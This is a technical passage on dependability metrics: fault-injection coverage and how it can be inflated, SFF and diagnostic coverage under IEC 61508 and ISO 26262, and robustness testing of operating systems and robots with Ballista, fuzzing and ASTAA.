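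*Estimation of coverage probabilities for dependability validation of fault-tolerant computing systems* (Constantinescu, 1994) handles this by sampling in three stages, covering inputs, injection times and locations. But the tester still has to decide which inputs are typical. *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* (Wang, Thunig and Schirmeier, 2024) reports that there is also no standard set of programs to test on. Researchers borrow programs from other fields, such as embedded systems, which makes it hard to compare coverage figures from different papers.

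Shortcuts that reduce the number of experiments can also distort the weights given to their results. Testing every possible bit flip is usually impractical. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, calculate that a program running for one second with one megabyte of memory would need about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ experiments, or 266 million years of computing. But many of those experiments are redundant. If a program writes a value to memory and reads it a million cycles later, flipping a given bit has the same effect at any time in between, so one experiment can represent them all. Flips in a value that the program overwrites before reading need no experiment, because they have no effect.

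With this method, Schirmeier and colleagues fully analyzed one of their test programs, SYNC2, in 19,553 experiments instead of more than a hundred million. But the tester then has to weight each result by the number of flips it represents. For SYNC2, they calculated coverage of 87.07% with these weights and 53.83% without them.

### How harmless instructions raise coverage

Even a correctly weighted coverage figure can mislead when used to compare two programs. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a tiny program that stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory and then sends them to an output. It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a flip could occur at 8 × 16 = 128 combinations of cycle and bit. Each letter occupies eight bits and is vulnerable for three cycles between being written and being read. A flip therefore corrupts the output in 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 of the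 128 cases, and coverage is 1 − 48/128 = 62.5%.

They then add four do-nothing instructions at the start of the program. The program now runs for 12 cycles, which gives 192 possible flips. The extra 64 are harmless because they occur before the program has stored anything. The same 48 flips corrupt the output, but coverage rises to 1 − 48/192 = 75%. With enough of these instructions, a programmer could bring coverage as close to 100% as desired without making the program any more resistant to faults.

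One possible reply is to count only the faults that become active, as Arlat and colleagues did with Delta-4, so that the do-nothing instructions no longer affect the result. Schirmeier and colleagues answer that a programmer could replace those instructions with ones that read the two memory locations and discard the values. The program would then read the flipped bits, so the faults would count as active and coverage would return to 75%. They also argue that what counts as "active" depends on how closely the testing tool examines the program.

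The same thing can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because real protection takes extra time and memory. Schirmeier and colleagues went back to two programs that they had protected in earlier work with checksums and duplicate copies of important data. They counted failures over every possible bit flip:

| Program | Coverage before | Coverage after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
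| BIN_SEM2 | 87.97% | 99.99% | 508 billion | 315 million |
| SYNC2 | 87.07% | 98.76% | 85.5 million | 502 million |

The protection cut BIN_SEM2's failures by a factor of about 1,600 but multiplied SYNC2's by nearly six, although coverage improved for both programs. BIN_SEM2 took almost no longer to run than before. SYNC2 took 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, which exposed it to about 60 times as many faults, so it failed more often despite surviving a larger share of them.

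Schirmeier and colleagues therefore propose comparing programs by their absolute number of failures. Let w be the number of possible bit flips during a run, F the number that cause a failure, and g the tiny probability that a given bit flips in a given cycle. The probability that a fault strikes during the run is approximately g × w, and the probability that it causes a failure is F/w. Multiplying the two gives:

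P(failure) ≈ (g × w) × (F/w) = g × F

The size of the program's fault space, w, cancels out. If both versions run on the same hardware, g is the same for both, so the ratio of their failure counts equals the ratio of their failure probabilities. The approximation ignores runs with two or more faults. This is safe for short programs at ordinary error rates, because the chance of even one fault in the one-second example is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

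A tester who can't inject every possible bit flip can test a random sample and estimate the total number of failures by multiplying the share of injections that cause failures by the number of possible flips. For example, if 20 of 1,000 injections cause failures and there are 50 million possible flips, the estimate is one million failures.

Schirmeier and colleagues list several published studies that compared programs by coverage, including one of their own, and warn that some of the protection methods in those studies may have made programs more likely to fail. Their calculation covers only single bit flips in memory, with every bit equally likely to flip at any moment. It also assumes that the two programs do the same job, since a program that does less work will usually have fewer chances to fail. The problem extends beyond software to the ratios used in safety certification.

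Coverage is still the right quantity for the two-unit formula, provided that p and c refer to the same set of faults. A designer who protects the software in each unit and puts the new, higher c into the formula also has to update p, because a program that runs 32 times as long will be exposed to more faults.

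## Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction in safety standards

Designers who follow IEC 61508 have to show how a safety device fails as well as how often. They split its failure rate into three parts:

- λS is the rate of safe failures, such as a shut-off valve closing when nobody told it to.
- λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the device's automatic self-tests detect.
- λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that the self-tests miss. These usually stay hidden until a periodic manual test or a real emergency.

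The usual unit is the FIT, which is one failure per billion hours of operation. Two ratios summarize the split, diagnostic coverage (DC) and safe failure fraction (SFF):

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

If a device has failure rates of 20 FIT safe, 60 FIT dangerous detected and 20 FIT dangerous undetected, its diagnostic coverage is 60/80 = 75% and its safe failure fraction is 80/100 = 80%.

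Diagnostic coverage is narrower than the coverage that fault injection estimates. It includes only dangerous failures, and it counts a failure as covered once the device has detected it, whatever happens next. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains that the safe failure fraction treats detected dangerous failures as safe because it assumes that someone repairs them immediately and takes other precautions in the meantime. Whether that assumption holds depends on the installation. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) notes that one system may shut the plant down when it detects a fault, while another only raises an alarm and relies on an operator to act.

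### Filling in the failure rates

The FMEA for the solvent tank used guessed scores, while a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) uses failure rates. Catelani, Ciani and Luongo (2012) go through the FMEDA worksheet column by column in *Functional Safety Assessment*. For each part, the analyst lists the failure modes, the share of failures in each mode, whether the mode is safe or dangerous, and the share of those failures that the diagnostics detect. Multiplying these shares by the part's failure rate gives the rates for the formulas.

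Suppose the tank's cut-out uses a smart sensor with its own temperature probe and chip. The sensor keeps its output on while the solvent is below 75 °C, and a relay cuts the heater's power whenever the output turns off. If a self-test finds a fault, the sensor turns its output off. The failure rates below are made up and given in FIT.

| Failure mode | Effect | Rate | Detected by self-test | λS | λDD | λDU |
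|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe signal lost | Chip registers a cold tank; heater can stay on | 50 | 90% | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Probe reads too low | Heater can stay on above 75 °C | 10 | 60% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Probe reads too high | Heater goes off too early | 5 | – | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip fails | Unknown; half counted as safe | 20 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Output stuck on | Heater can stay on above 75 °C | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
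| Output drops out | Heater goes off | 5 | – | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Analysts usually take the failure rates of electronic parts from handbooks and seldom get them by watching the device fail. Two common handbooks for chips are SN 29500 and IEC 62380, which need little more than a rough count of the transistors. Analog Devices' *50% Safe* shows that moving up a band in SN 29500, from 50,000–500,000 transistors to 500,000–5 million, might raise the rate only from 60 to 70 FIT. Manufacturers' own rates tend to be too low, often by a factor of ten or more according to Hauge and colleagues.

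The split between safe and dangerous failures is often an assumption. A company that buys an ordinary chip can't see its internal design, so IEC 61508 lets analysts count half of a complex component's failures as safe and half as dangerous. SFF then equals 50% + DC/2. A chip with no self-tests has an SFF of 50%, and one whose self-tests detect 80% of dangerous failures has an SFF of 90%.

The worked example in part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) uses a chip with a failure rate of 744 FIT. As Analog Devices reconstructs it, the example counts open and short circuits, which make up 30% of the failures, as entirely dangerous and assumes the other 70% split evenly between safe and dangerous. Dangerous failures are then 65% of the total. With 90% of them detected, 6.5% of all failures are dangerous and undetected, so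 the SFF is 93.5%. Catelani and colleagues criticize the even split because a designer who counts too many failures as safe gets a higher SFF and may then build in too little redundancy.

Diagnostic coverage values may also come from a list. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics*, the manual for a software tool that fills in these worksheets, describes catalogs from which the analyst can choose safety mechanisms, each with a default coverage. The tool leaves out transient faults, such as bit flips, unless the analyst chooses to include them.

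That choice can determine the result. In Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, the same engineer considers a microcontroller with one megabit of memory that has a bit-flip rate of 1,000 FIT. Error-correcting code catches nearly all the flips, giving the memory an SFF of about 99.9%. The memory accounts for so much of the chip's total failure rate that the rest of the chip has little effect on its overall SFF. The chip could have about 9 FIT of other dangerous failures, with no diagnostics for them, and still reach 99%. The engineer calls this bad practice but says a designer could still claim to comply with the standard.

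### What injection can check

Fault injection can replace the assumed figures in the detection column with measured ones. For the first row of the sensor's table, a tester could disconnect the probe in different ways and at different temperatures and record whether the self-test turns the output off in time. Under the sample-size formula given earlier, supporting the 90% figure with 95% confidence would take 29 injections without a miss, and supporting 99% would take 299. Catelani and colleagues think 99% is probably impractical to demonstrate by test because of the number of failures required. Injection makes such samples easier to obtain, though each injected fault still has to represent the failure mode in its row.

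The same experiments can check the effect column, for instance by showing whether the chip registers a cold tank when the signal disappears. They can't check the failure rates or the share of failures in each mode, so even perfect injection results would not correct an SFF calculated from a bad handbook figure. The chip's row is the hardest to test because "chip fails" doesn't specify a fault to inject.

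### How IEC 61508 limits the claim

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. Each level is ten times as strict as the one below. For a safety function that operates only in rare emergencies, such as the tank's cut-out, SIL 2 requires fewer than one failure per 100 demands.

The sensor easily meets this target on paper. If its owners test it once a year, a dangerous undetected failure lasts half a year on average before they find it. The probability that such a failure has disabled the sensor when the tank overheats is therefore about:

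20 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 4,380 hours ≈ 0.00009

This is more than 100 times better than SIL 2 requires, although the relay's failures would add to the failure probability. Designers also have to satisfy architectural constraints, which limit the SIL they can claim for a given hardware layout. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, say the constraints are meant to stop designers from using overly optimistic probabilities to justify layouts that are too simple. A probability may be too optimistic because it uses uncertain failure rates or leaves out software faults or a failure mode that nobody thought of.

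Under the original method, now called Route 1H, the limit depends on SFF and on hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of dangerous failures that a subsystem can have without losing its safety function. A single sensor has an HFT of 0. Two sensors have an HFT of 1 if either can cut the power by itself, and so do three sensors if any two of them can cut it together. The table gives the highest permitted SIL for complex components, which the standard calls type B.

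| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A component is type A if its failure modes are well defined, its behavior after a fault is completely predictable, and there is enough dependable data on its dangerous failures. Otherwise it is type B. Simple valves are often type A, while components that run application software are often type B. The limits for type A are mostly one level higher than those for type B.

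The tank's smart sensor, with an SFF of 80%, can support only SIL 1 by itself. To claim SIL 2, the designer has to add a second sensor or raise the SFF to 90%. This constraint applies separately to the sensors, the logic and the relay or valve that acts on their signal, and the whole function is limited to the level of its weakest subsystem.

### The car industry's two metrics

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has its own integrity levels, from A to the most demanding, D. Its single-point fault metric resembles SFF. It is the share of the failure rate of safety-related hardware that does not leave a single fault able to violate a safety goal. A second figure, the latent fault metric, covers faults that do no harm at first but stay hidden until another fault occurs. Ansys lists the standard's default targets:

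| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 97% | 80% |
| D | 99% | 90% |

A broken self-test is a typical latent fault. If the self-tests in the tank's sensor stop working without anyone noticing, the sensor still measures temperature correctly, but its rate of dangerous undetected failures rises from 20 to 80 FIT because the self-tests no longer detect the other 60. Devices with better diagnostics depend on them more, and with a DC of 99%, losing the self-tests multiplies the dangerous undetected rate by 100.

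Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* reports finding no equivalent of the latent fault metric in the hardware part of IEC 61508. That standard does not define a failure of the self-tests as dangerous, since the safety function still works. Machinery standards go further. ISO 13849 assumes that the diagnostics fail dangerously no more than half as often as the safety function. IEC 62061 requires the diagnostics either to be as dependable as the safety function or, if the function is fully tested only every ten years, to be tested separately every two years.

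### Raising the ratio without reducing the danger

Suppose the sensor's maker switches to a cheaper power supply that adds 100 FIT to the failure rate. When the supply fails, the sensor's output turns off and the relay cuts the heater's power, so all of these failures are safe. The table compares this change with an improvement to the self-tests that halves the dangerous undetected rate.

| Design | λS | λDD | λDU | DC | SFF | Highest SIL for one sensor |
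|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 80% | SIL 1 |
| Cheaper power supply | 120 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 90% | SIL 2 |
| Better self-tests | 20 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 90% | SIL 2 |

Both changes move the sensor up to SIL 2, but the cheaper power supply does not make it less dangerous. It only makes the sensor's own faults shut the heater down more often, at 180 FIT instead of 80. An engineer who later fitted a better power supply would lower the SFF to 80% and could no longer claim SIL 2.

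Adding harmless instructions to a program raises its measured coverage in the same way. Any score that divides acceptable failures by all failures has this weakness, including the share of an AI model's failures in which it reports that it could not do the task. If the power supply counted as safety-related hardware, ISO 26262's single-point fault metric would also rise from 80% to 90%, enough for level B.

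Lundteigen and Rausand raised this problem in 2006, along with two others. Vendors calculate failure rates under different assumptions, so their SFFs may not be comparable. The standard also doesn't clearly separate a diagnostic test, which counts toward SFF, from a periodic manual test, which doesn't. Some engineers wanted partial stroke tests, in which a valve moves only part of the way, to count toward SFF. Lundteigen and Rausand asked whether it should matter if such a test ran every week or every two months.

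They suggested replacing SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction, which is λDD divided by the total failure rate. For the three designs in the table, it would be 60%, 30% and 70%, so the cheaper power supply would lower the score. They saw reason to penalize safe failures, because false alarms and needless shutdowns wear out equipment, reduce people's confidence in alarms and can make restarting hazardous. But this ratio would underrate a device designed to fail safe. If 95% of a valve's failures spring it closed and no self-test catches the other 5%, its SFF is 95% and its diagnostic failure fraction is zero. Its DC would also be zero, which is why Analog Devices' engineer calls DC an even worse metric than SFF.

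### Whether the constraint improves safety

Other critics doubt that SFF should limit the SIL at all. Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, modeled the systems that this constraint should affect most and calculated how often hazardous events would occur. They found that the constraint had a negligible benefit in some cases and did more than negligible harm in others, and they recommended putting it on hold. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, accepted that designers may need some constraint on architecture to compensate for systematic failures, but called SFF "an unnecessary concept" for setting it.

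An engineer at Analog Devices compares two devices that each have 50 FIT of undetected dangerous failures, a rate low enough for SIL 3. The first uses expensive, reliable parts and has no diagnostics. The second uses cheap parts that fail at 5,000 FIT, or about once in 23 years, with self-tests that catch 99% of the failures. The second device qualifies for SIL 3. But if all of the first device's failures are dangerous, its SFF is zero, and IEC 61508 doesn't allow it to be used alone as a complex component. To comply, its maker has to add diagnostics or redundancy, which makes the device more complex.

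The engineer asked people on LinkedIn which kind of system they would prefer, and the 58 votes split evenly. Ten voters belonged to the IEC working group responsible for the standard, and seven of them chose the reliable system with an SFF of zero. An informal poll is weak evidence about engineers in general, but it shows that some of the people maintaining the standard shared the doubt.

Some who voted for the system with diagnostics seemed to assume that its real failure rate, including design mistakes, would be lower than the other system's even though the predicted rates were equal. This is the best argument for the constraint. If predicted rates are often wrong by a factor of ten, a requirement that does not depend on them makes sense. SFF partly meets this need, because it stays the same if all the failure rates are wrong by the same factor, but the number of dangerous failures still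 changes by that factor. If both devices in the engineer's example fail ten times as often as predicted, each has 500 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, and the one with an SFF of 99% is no safer. Diagnostics help more when the analyst has missed a failure mode, since a self-test may catch it anyway. The FMEDA does not include this benefit, because it measures coverage only of the failure modes on its list.

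Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is a stronger safeguard against a wrong failure rate, because a second sensor can still cut the power when the first fails more often than expected. But it costs more and doesn't help if both sensors fail for the same reason. The engineer is less critical of SFF than the post's title suggests, and concludes that simple rules can't cover every case and that SFF may be a good compromise.

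### How the standards have changed

The first edition of IEC 61508, from 1998, counted any failure that was not dangerous as safe. A designer could therefore raise the safe failure fraction (SFF) by adding parts that played no role in the safety function. Hauge and colleagues, whose method is widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, had already excluded such failures from their calculations. They call these failures non-critical and give the example of a minor hydraulic oil leak that doesn't stop a valve from working.

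The second edition, published in 2010, excludes from the SFF failures that have no effect on the safety function and failures of parts that play no role in it. Analog Devices gives the example of a chip with no diagnostics and 100 FIT of failures, of which 50 FIT have no effect, 25 FIT are safe and 25 FIT are dangerous. Its SFF was 75% under the 1998 rules but is 50% under the 2010 rules, below the 60% threshold. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the new edition emphasized that only failures that force a safe state, such as a needless shutdown, count as "safe". This doesn't prevent the maneuver with the cheap power supply, because every failure of that supply shuts the heater down.

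The 2010 edition also added Route 2H, which sets the minimum HFT for each SIL without using SFF. Analog Devices describes this route as one outcome of a big debate about SFF in the IEC committee around 2008. Designers who use it need extensive field failure data and must allow for the uncertainty in that data. According to PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, they must be more than 90% confident of meeting the target failure probability.

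The certification company exida favors the new route. *Criteria for the Application of IEC 61508:2010 Route 2H*, an exida paper, promotes it as a method that "does not impose artificial redundancy", though the paper also promotes exida's own failure databases as meeting the data requirements. Analog Devices' engineer argues that the maker of a newly designed electronic module can't use Route 2H because the module has no field history, and that the redundancy the route requires is a burden for products such as robots, where space, weight and cost matter.

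IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508, never relied on SFF as heavily. Its 2003 edition used SFF only for programmable controllers. For sensors and valves, it required the same redundancy regardless of SFF, equal to what IEC 61508 requires of complex components with an SFF between 60% and 90%. PTQ reports that the 2016 edition has the same redundancy table as Route 2H. A plant designer can therefore choose how many sensors to install without calculating an SFF, but a company certifying a new sensor under IEC 61508 still needs one because it has no field data.

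The half-safe assumption appears unchanged in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 uses it in an example. While the IEC was preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, Analog Devices reported that no national committee had yet asked to remove the assumption. The company's engineer expected the new edition to set clearer requirements for diagnostics.

### Failures without a rate

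DC, SFF and the ISO 26262 metrics are all ratios of random hardware failure rates. They leave out systematic failures, which Hauge and colleagues say can be the largest contributor to the probability that a safety function fails. Their method estimates a rate for systematic failures from operating experience. IEC 61508 mostly avoids estimating this rate because it is hard to predict and varies between installations.

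Instead, the standard assigns a device a "systematic capability", which limits the SIL of the functions it may serve. In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Olwen (2020), the system safety specialist Peter Ladkin explains that the more of the recommended development techniques a company has used, the higher the capability it can claim. He agrees with the general idea but is wary of how the standard applies it, because the assessor checks whether the company used a technique, not how or why. Olwen, replying to him, thinks the standard has fudged the issue.

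Safe failure fraction (SFF) and hardware fault tolerance (HFT) don't reflect design mistakes, even in redundant systems. Two identical sensors with an SFF of 90% each can together support SIL 3, and a design mistake they share would not lower either measure.

In an example that closely resembles the Kewaunee case, Hauge and colleagues describe a valve that closes in every regular test but lacks the force to close against the pressure of a real emergency. An FMEDA of Kewaunee's solenoid valve would have had rows for a broken spring and a jammed core, each with a failure rate. A working spring that was too weak for the plant's air pressure would have had no row, because that mismatch has no failure rate, so the valve could have had an SFF of 99% and still let the air through.

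## Testing software with exceptional inputs

Engineers can look for the conditions that trigger a design mistake, even though they can't assign it a failure rate. In software, the trigger is often an exceptional input, which is one that a component's specification doesn't allow. Examples include a negative length and the address of memory the program has already released. A component is robust if it behaves correctly despite such inputs.

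Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding these problems. Testers often measure which parts of a program their tests have run. This can reveal that a check for negative lengths never ran, but not that the programmer forgot to write one, as Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) point out in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*.

### How Ballista builds its tests

Kropp and colleagues describe Ballista, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that automatically generates tests for exceptional inputs. It needs only the name of a function and the data types of its parameters. For each data type, the researchers wrote a pool of valid and invalid values. The integers include 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer can store. The pointers include null (an address that refers to nothing), the address of released memory, and the addresses of usable blocks of various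 sizes. Ballista calls the function with every combination of these values for its parameters.

For example, the function `read` copies data from a file into memory. It takes a file handle, the address of a memory buffer, and the number of bytes to copy. With 13 handles, 15 buffers and 16 lengths, Ballista runs 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. When a function has more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista tests a sample of 5,000, which gives a failure rate within one percentage point of the rate from testing them all.

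Some test values must be set up before the call. To test a function with a handle to a deleted file, Ballista creates a file, opens it and deletes it, then calls the function and cleans up. Twenty data types, with 190 values between them, were enough to test 233 functions.

The pool of test values includes valid ones because one exceptional input can hide the effect of another. On several operating systems, `write` returns normally when the length is zero, even if the buffer address is null, but the program crashes when the address is null and the length is ordinary. Tests without ordinary lengths would miss this failure.

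### Grading the response

Suppose a program closes a file, then calls `read` with the old handle and a null buffer. A robust operating system rejects the call and returns an error code, so the program can react. Koopman, Sung and colleagues grade other responses on the CRASH scale, which they define in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*:

| Grade | What happens after the call |
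|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system crashes or hangs, or other programs fail too |
| Restart | The call never returns, and someone has to kill the program |
| Abort | The program terminates abnormally, for example because of an attempt to use the null address |
| Silent | The call returns as if it had succeeded |
| Hindering | The call returns an error code that has nothing to do with the actual problem |

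Both the handle and the buffer are wrong here, so an error code for either is acceptable. If only the handle were wrong, a code for an invalid memory address would count as hindering, since it could lead the program to attempt the wrong repair.

The grades run from most to least severe for an ordinary workstation, but the order can differ for other systems. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually assume that a broken component will stop quickly and visibly so that another can take over. They may therefore consider an abort less serious than a silent failure or a hang.

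### Results for POSIX and Windows

Kropp and colleagues ran Ballista on ten operating systems that implement POSIX, a standard set of functions that Unix-like systems offer to programs. They counted only the first three grades, which can be detected without knowing what a function is supposed to do. The operating system reports whether a program terminated abnormally, and a timer detects programs that hang. The table shows six of the ten systems.

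| System | Functions with at least one failure | Average failure rate per function | Function that crashed the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 42% | 10.0% | None |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 49% | 11.9% | `setpgid` |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 45% | 12.5% | None |
| Irix 6.2 | 42% | 12.6% | `munmap` |
| HP-UX 10.20 | 51% | 13.1% | `mmap` |
| QNX 4.24 | 63% | 22.7% | None |

Of the ten systems, AIX had the lowest failure rate and QNX the highest. Nearly all the failures were aborts. The rates exclude catastrophic failures because a system crash made it difficult to keep the data. QNX therefore looks worst by average failure rate, even though a single function call could crash three of the other systems.

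Kropp and colleagues averaged the failure rates of the individual functions so that functions with thousands of input combinations would not dominate the result. On AIX, about 18% of all tests failed, but the average failure rate per function was 10%.

These percentages are better for comparing systems, since each system received the same values, and do not predict how often a system will fail in service. Like a coverage estimate from equally weighted faults, they depend on which values the testers chose, and real programs pass null addresses far less often than Ballista does. All ten systems were mature products, yet their failure rates differed by more than a factor of two, which an ordinary performance test would not have shown.

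Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) report more than two million tests in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*. They tested 237 functions and system calls on six versions of Windows and ran similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could crash the whole operating system on Windows 95, 98 and CE. The researchers saw no system crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux. Linux handled bad system calls more gracefully than NT and 2000, but those two did better with bad calls to the C library, a collection of standard functions for C programs.

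Over the whole project, the Ballista team tested 30 systems and found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system with one bad call.

### Estimating silent failures

A crash is a failure whatever the function was supposed to do, but a successful return may be correct. For example, a function can reasonably ignore a null buffer if it was called to write zero bytes. To identify silent failures, a tester has to know which error each function should have reported for each combination of inputs. Kropp and colleagues saw no practical way to work this out for hundreds of functions.

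Hardware usually protects memory in large blocks called pages, so the operating system often can't detect a program reading one byte past the end of a 16-byte buffer. Koopman and colleagues thought it unreasonable to blame the operating system for this, so when they counted silent failures from bad addresses, they included only null and −1, which are never valid.

Testers can estimate how often systems fail silently by running the same tests on several systems and comparing the results, so they don't need a specification for every function. If nine systems return an error and the tenth reports success, the tenth has probably failed silently. This method misses any test on which all the systems fail silently. It can also count a failure when a system correctly accepts the input, so testers still need to check some of the disagreements by hand.

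*The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) reports results for 15 systems, including how often they failed to report an error. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of the exceptional tests produced an error code, 18% to 33% ended in an abort, and about 6% to 19% gave no indication of error. These shares are higher than the 1998 failure rates partly because they exclude tests in which all inputs were valid.

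Leaving out silent failures can change which system looks best. When Koopman and colleagues compared five operating systems, FTX, which ran on Stratus high-availability computers, had the fewest failures overall and was the only one that never hung a program. QNX had many aborts but fewer silent failures than FTX, so a buyer mainly worried about undetected errors would have had reason to prefer QNX.

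### Random inputs

Fuzz testing is simpler than Ballista because the tester gives a program random characters and checks whether it crashes or hangs. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began using it on Unix utilities, such as text editors and compilers, in 1988. In their first published study, in 1990, the group could crash 25–33% of the utilities on each version of Unix tested. Software engineering journals and conferences were hostile to the paper, according to Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*.

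Thirty years later, fuzz testing was widely used, and Miller and colleagues repeated the study with much the same basic method:

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung in 2020 | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) | 9% in 1995 |
| macOS | 76 | 12 (16%) | 7% in 2006 |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) | – |

The higher rates don't necessarily mean that the software got worse, because the sets of utilities were different and the 2020 tests used much larger files. Three of the nine Linux failures occurred only with files bigger than any in the earlier studies, and the Linux rate would be 8% without those failures. The macOS rate would still be higher than in 2006.

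Many of the bugs were simple. The utility `checknr`, which looks for unmatched delimiters in documents, can store 100 open ones but never checks whether it has run out of space, a bug that dates from 1994. The parser generator `bison` hung on a file containing a single carriage return. Other failures came from bugs in error-handling code.

Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. None crashed, but three hung, whereas only one of the standard versions did. At least two of the three were still working, but so slowly that the researchers estimated one would have needed 155 hours to process its input.

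Purely random input often fails a program's first checks. In 1995, when Miller's group sent random data to programs with graphical interfaces, most of it got no further than the code that reads incoming messages. The group reached deeper code and found more bugs by making the messages increasingly valid. Ballista's mixture of valid and invalid values serves a similar purpose.

Neither method needs a description of correct behavior if the tester looks only for crashes and hangs. Testing this way takes little effort, but a utility passes even if it reads garbage and prints a plausible wrong answer.

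### Robots and autonomous vehicles

A robot that keeps running with a wrong value can be more dangerous than one whose software crashes. Hutchison, Zizyte, Koopman and colleagues adapted Ballista's approach to robots in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*. Over five years, they tested 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries with a tool called ASTAA.

Calling one function at a time doesn't work well on a robot, which has to start up, build a map of its surroundings and keep adjusting its movements to sensor readings. ASTAA instead intercepts messages between the robot's components while the robot is running. A test might replace the speed in every message on one channel with an exceptional value for two seconds and leave everything else unchanged.

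ASTAA also monitors safety rules, such as the rule that a robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Crashes and hangs revealed about 69% of the bugs the team analyzed, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or hang, so a test that looked only for crashes and hangs would have missed them.

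One robot checked whether its current speed was above a limit. ASTAA replaced the speed with NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. A test of whether NaN is greater than another number always returns "false", so the robot never detected that it was over the limit and kept accelerating, while its software appeared to be working normally.

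Hutchison and colleagues analyzed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. For 133 of them, they could tell whether the bad message alone was enough to trigger the bug. In 74 of those cases, the robot also had to receive other messages before or after it, such as a command to go into reverse. Even so, 42% of the bugs needed only one bad value in one field of one message, and another 22% needed several bad fields in a single message. Most of the systems were prototypes, and the team did not compare ASTAA with other testing methods, so we can't tell from these figures how common such bugs are in finished products.

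Simple checks on incoming data could also have prevented most of the bugs. The team judged that checking individual values, for example by rejecting NaN or a number outside its permitted range, would have prevented 58. Preventing another 40 would have required checking that values agreed with each other, such as an array's stated size and its height and width. Neither kind of check would have prevented the remaining 14.

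### Who should check the inputs, and what it costs

Software vendors can argue that callers are responsible for passing valid inputs. Koopman and colleagues report that QNX, in its testing, had treated failures caused by invalid inputs as bugs in the application, and they concede that this is "true from a certain point of view". The POSIX standard doesn't require every function to recover from bad input. On one system, two functions that jump to a given place in a program failed every Ballista test, but they probably couldn't have handled most invalid addresses any better.

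*A Black Box Tool for Robustness Testing of REST Services* takes the opposite position, that web services should cope with anything a client sends. Clients may make mistakes because the documentation doesn't match the service. The case for checking inputs is stronger here than inside a single program, because the operator of a web service doesn't control the software that calls it.

Developers may also believe that a bad input will never occur. The ASTAA team found that one robot arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and hit its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool on its end. They then fixed the bug. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) addresses this kind of disagreement with a method that starts with a bug in a small unit of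 code, then works outwards to find an input at the system's external interface that triggers it.

The other common objection is that checks make software slower. In an experiment on three systems, added checks improved robustness at least fivefold and slowed the software by less than 5% in nearly every case, usually by less than 2%. More recently, Google added checks to the standard C++ library that its programs use. wrocpp's *hardened stdlib*, a guide for C++ programmers, cites a standards committee paper that puts the average slowdown at 0.3% across hundreds of millions of lines of code. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. Google made them the default on its production servers and called the performance impact "surprisingly low", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*

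Tools that check every use of memory can make a program take about twice as long to run, so developers often use them for testing and turn them off in production. A few checks in code that runs very often cause most of the slowdown, so developers can keep most of the others. Speed is therefore a reasonable objection to particular checks, but it doesn't justify leaving out a test for a null address or NaN.

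Google's figures measure the overhead of detecting a bad input but don't include recovering from it. If a program tries to read item 42 in a list of three, the hardened library stops it. This is safer than silently reading whatever is in that part of memory, but it still counts as an abort on the CRASH scale. To keep the program running, a programmer has to write code that handles the error.

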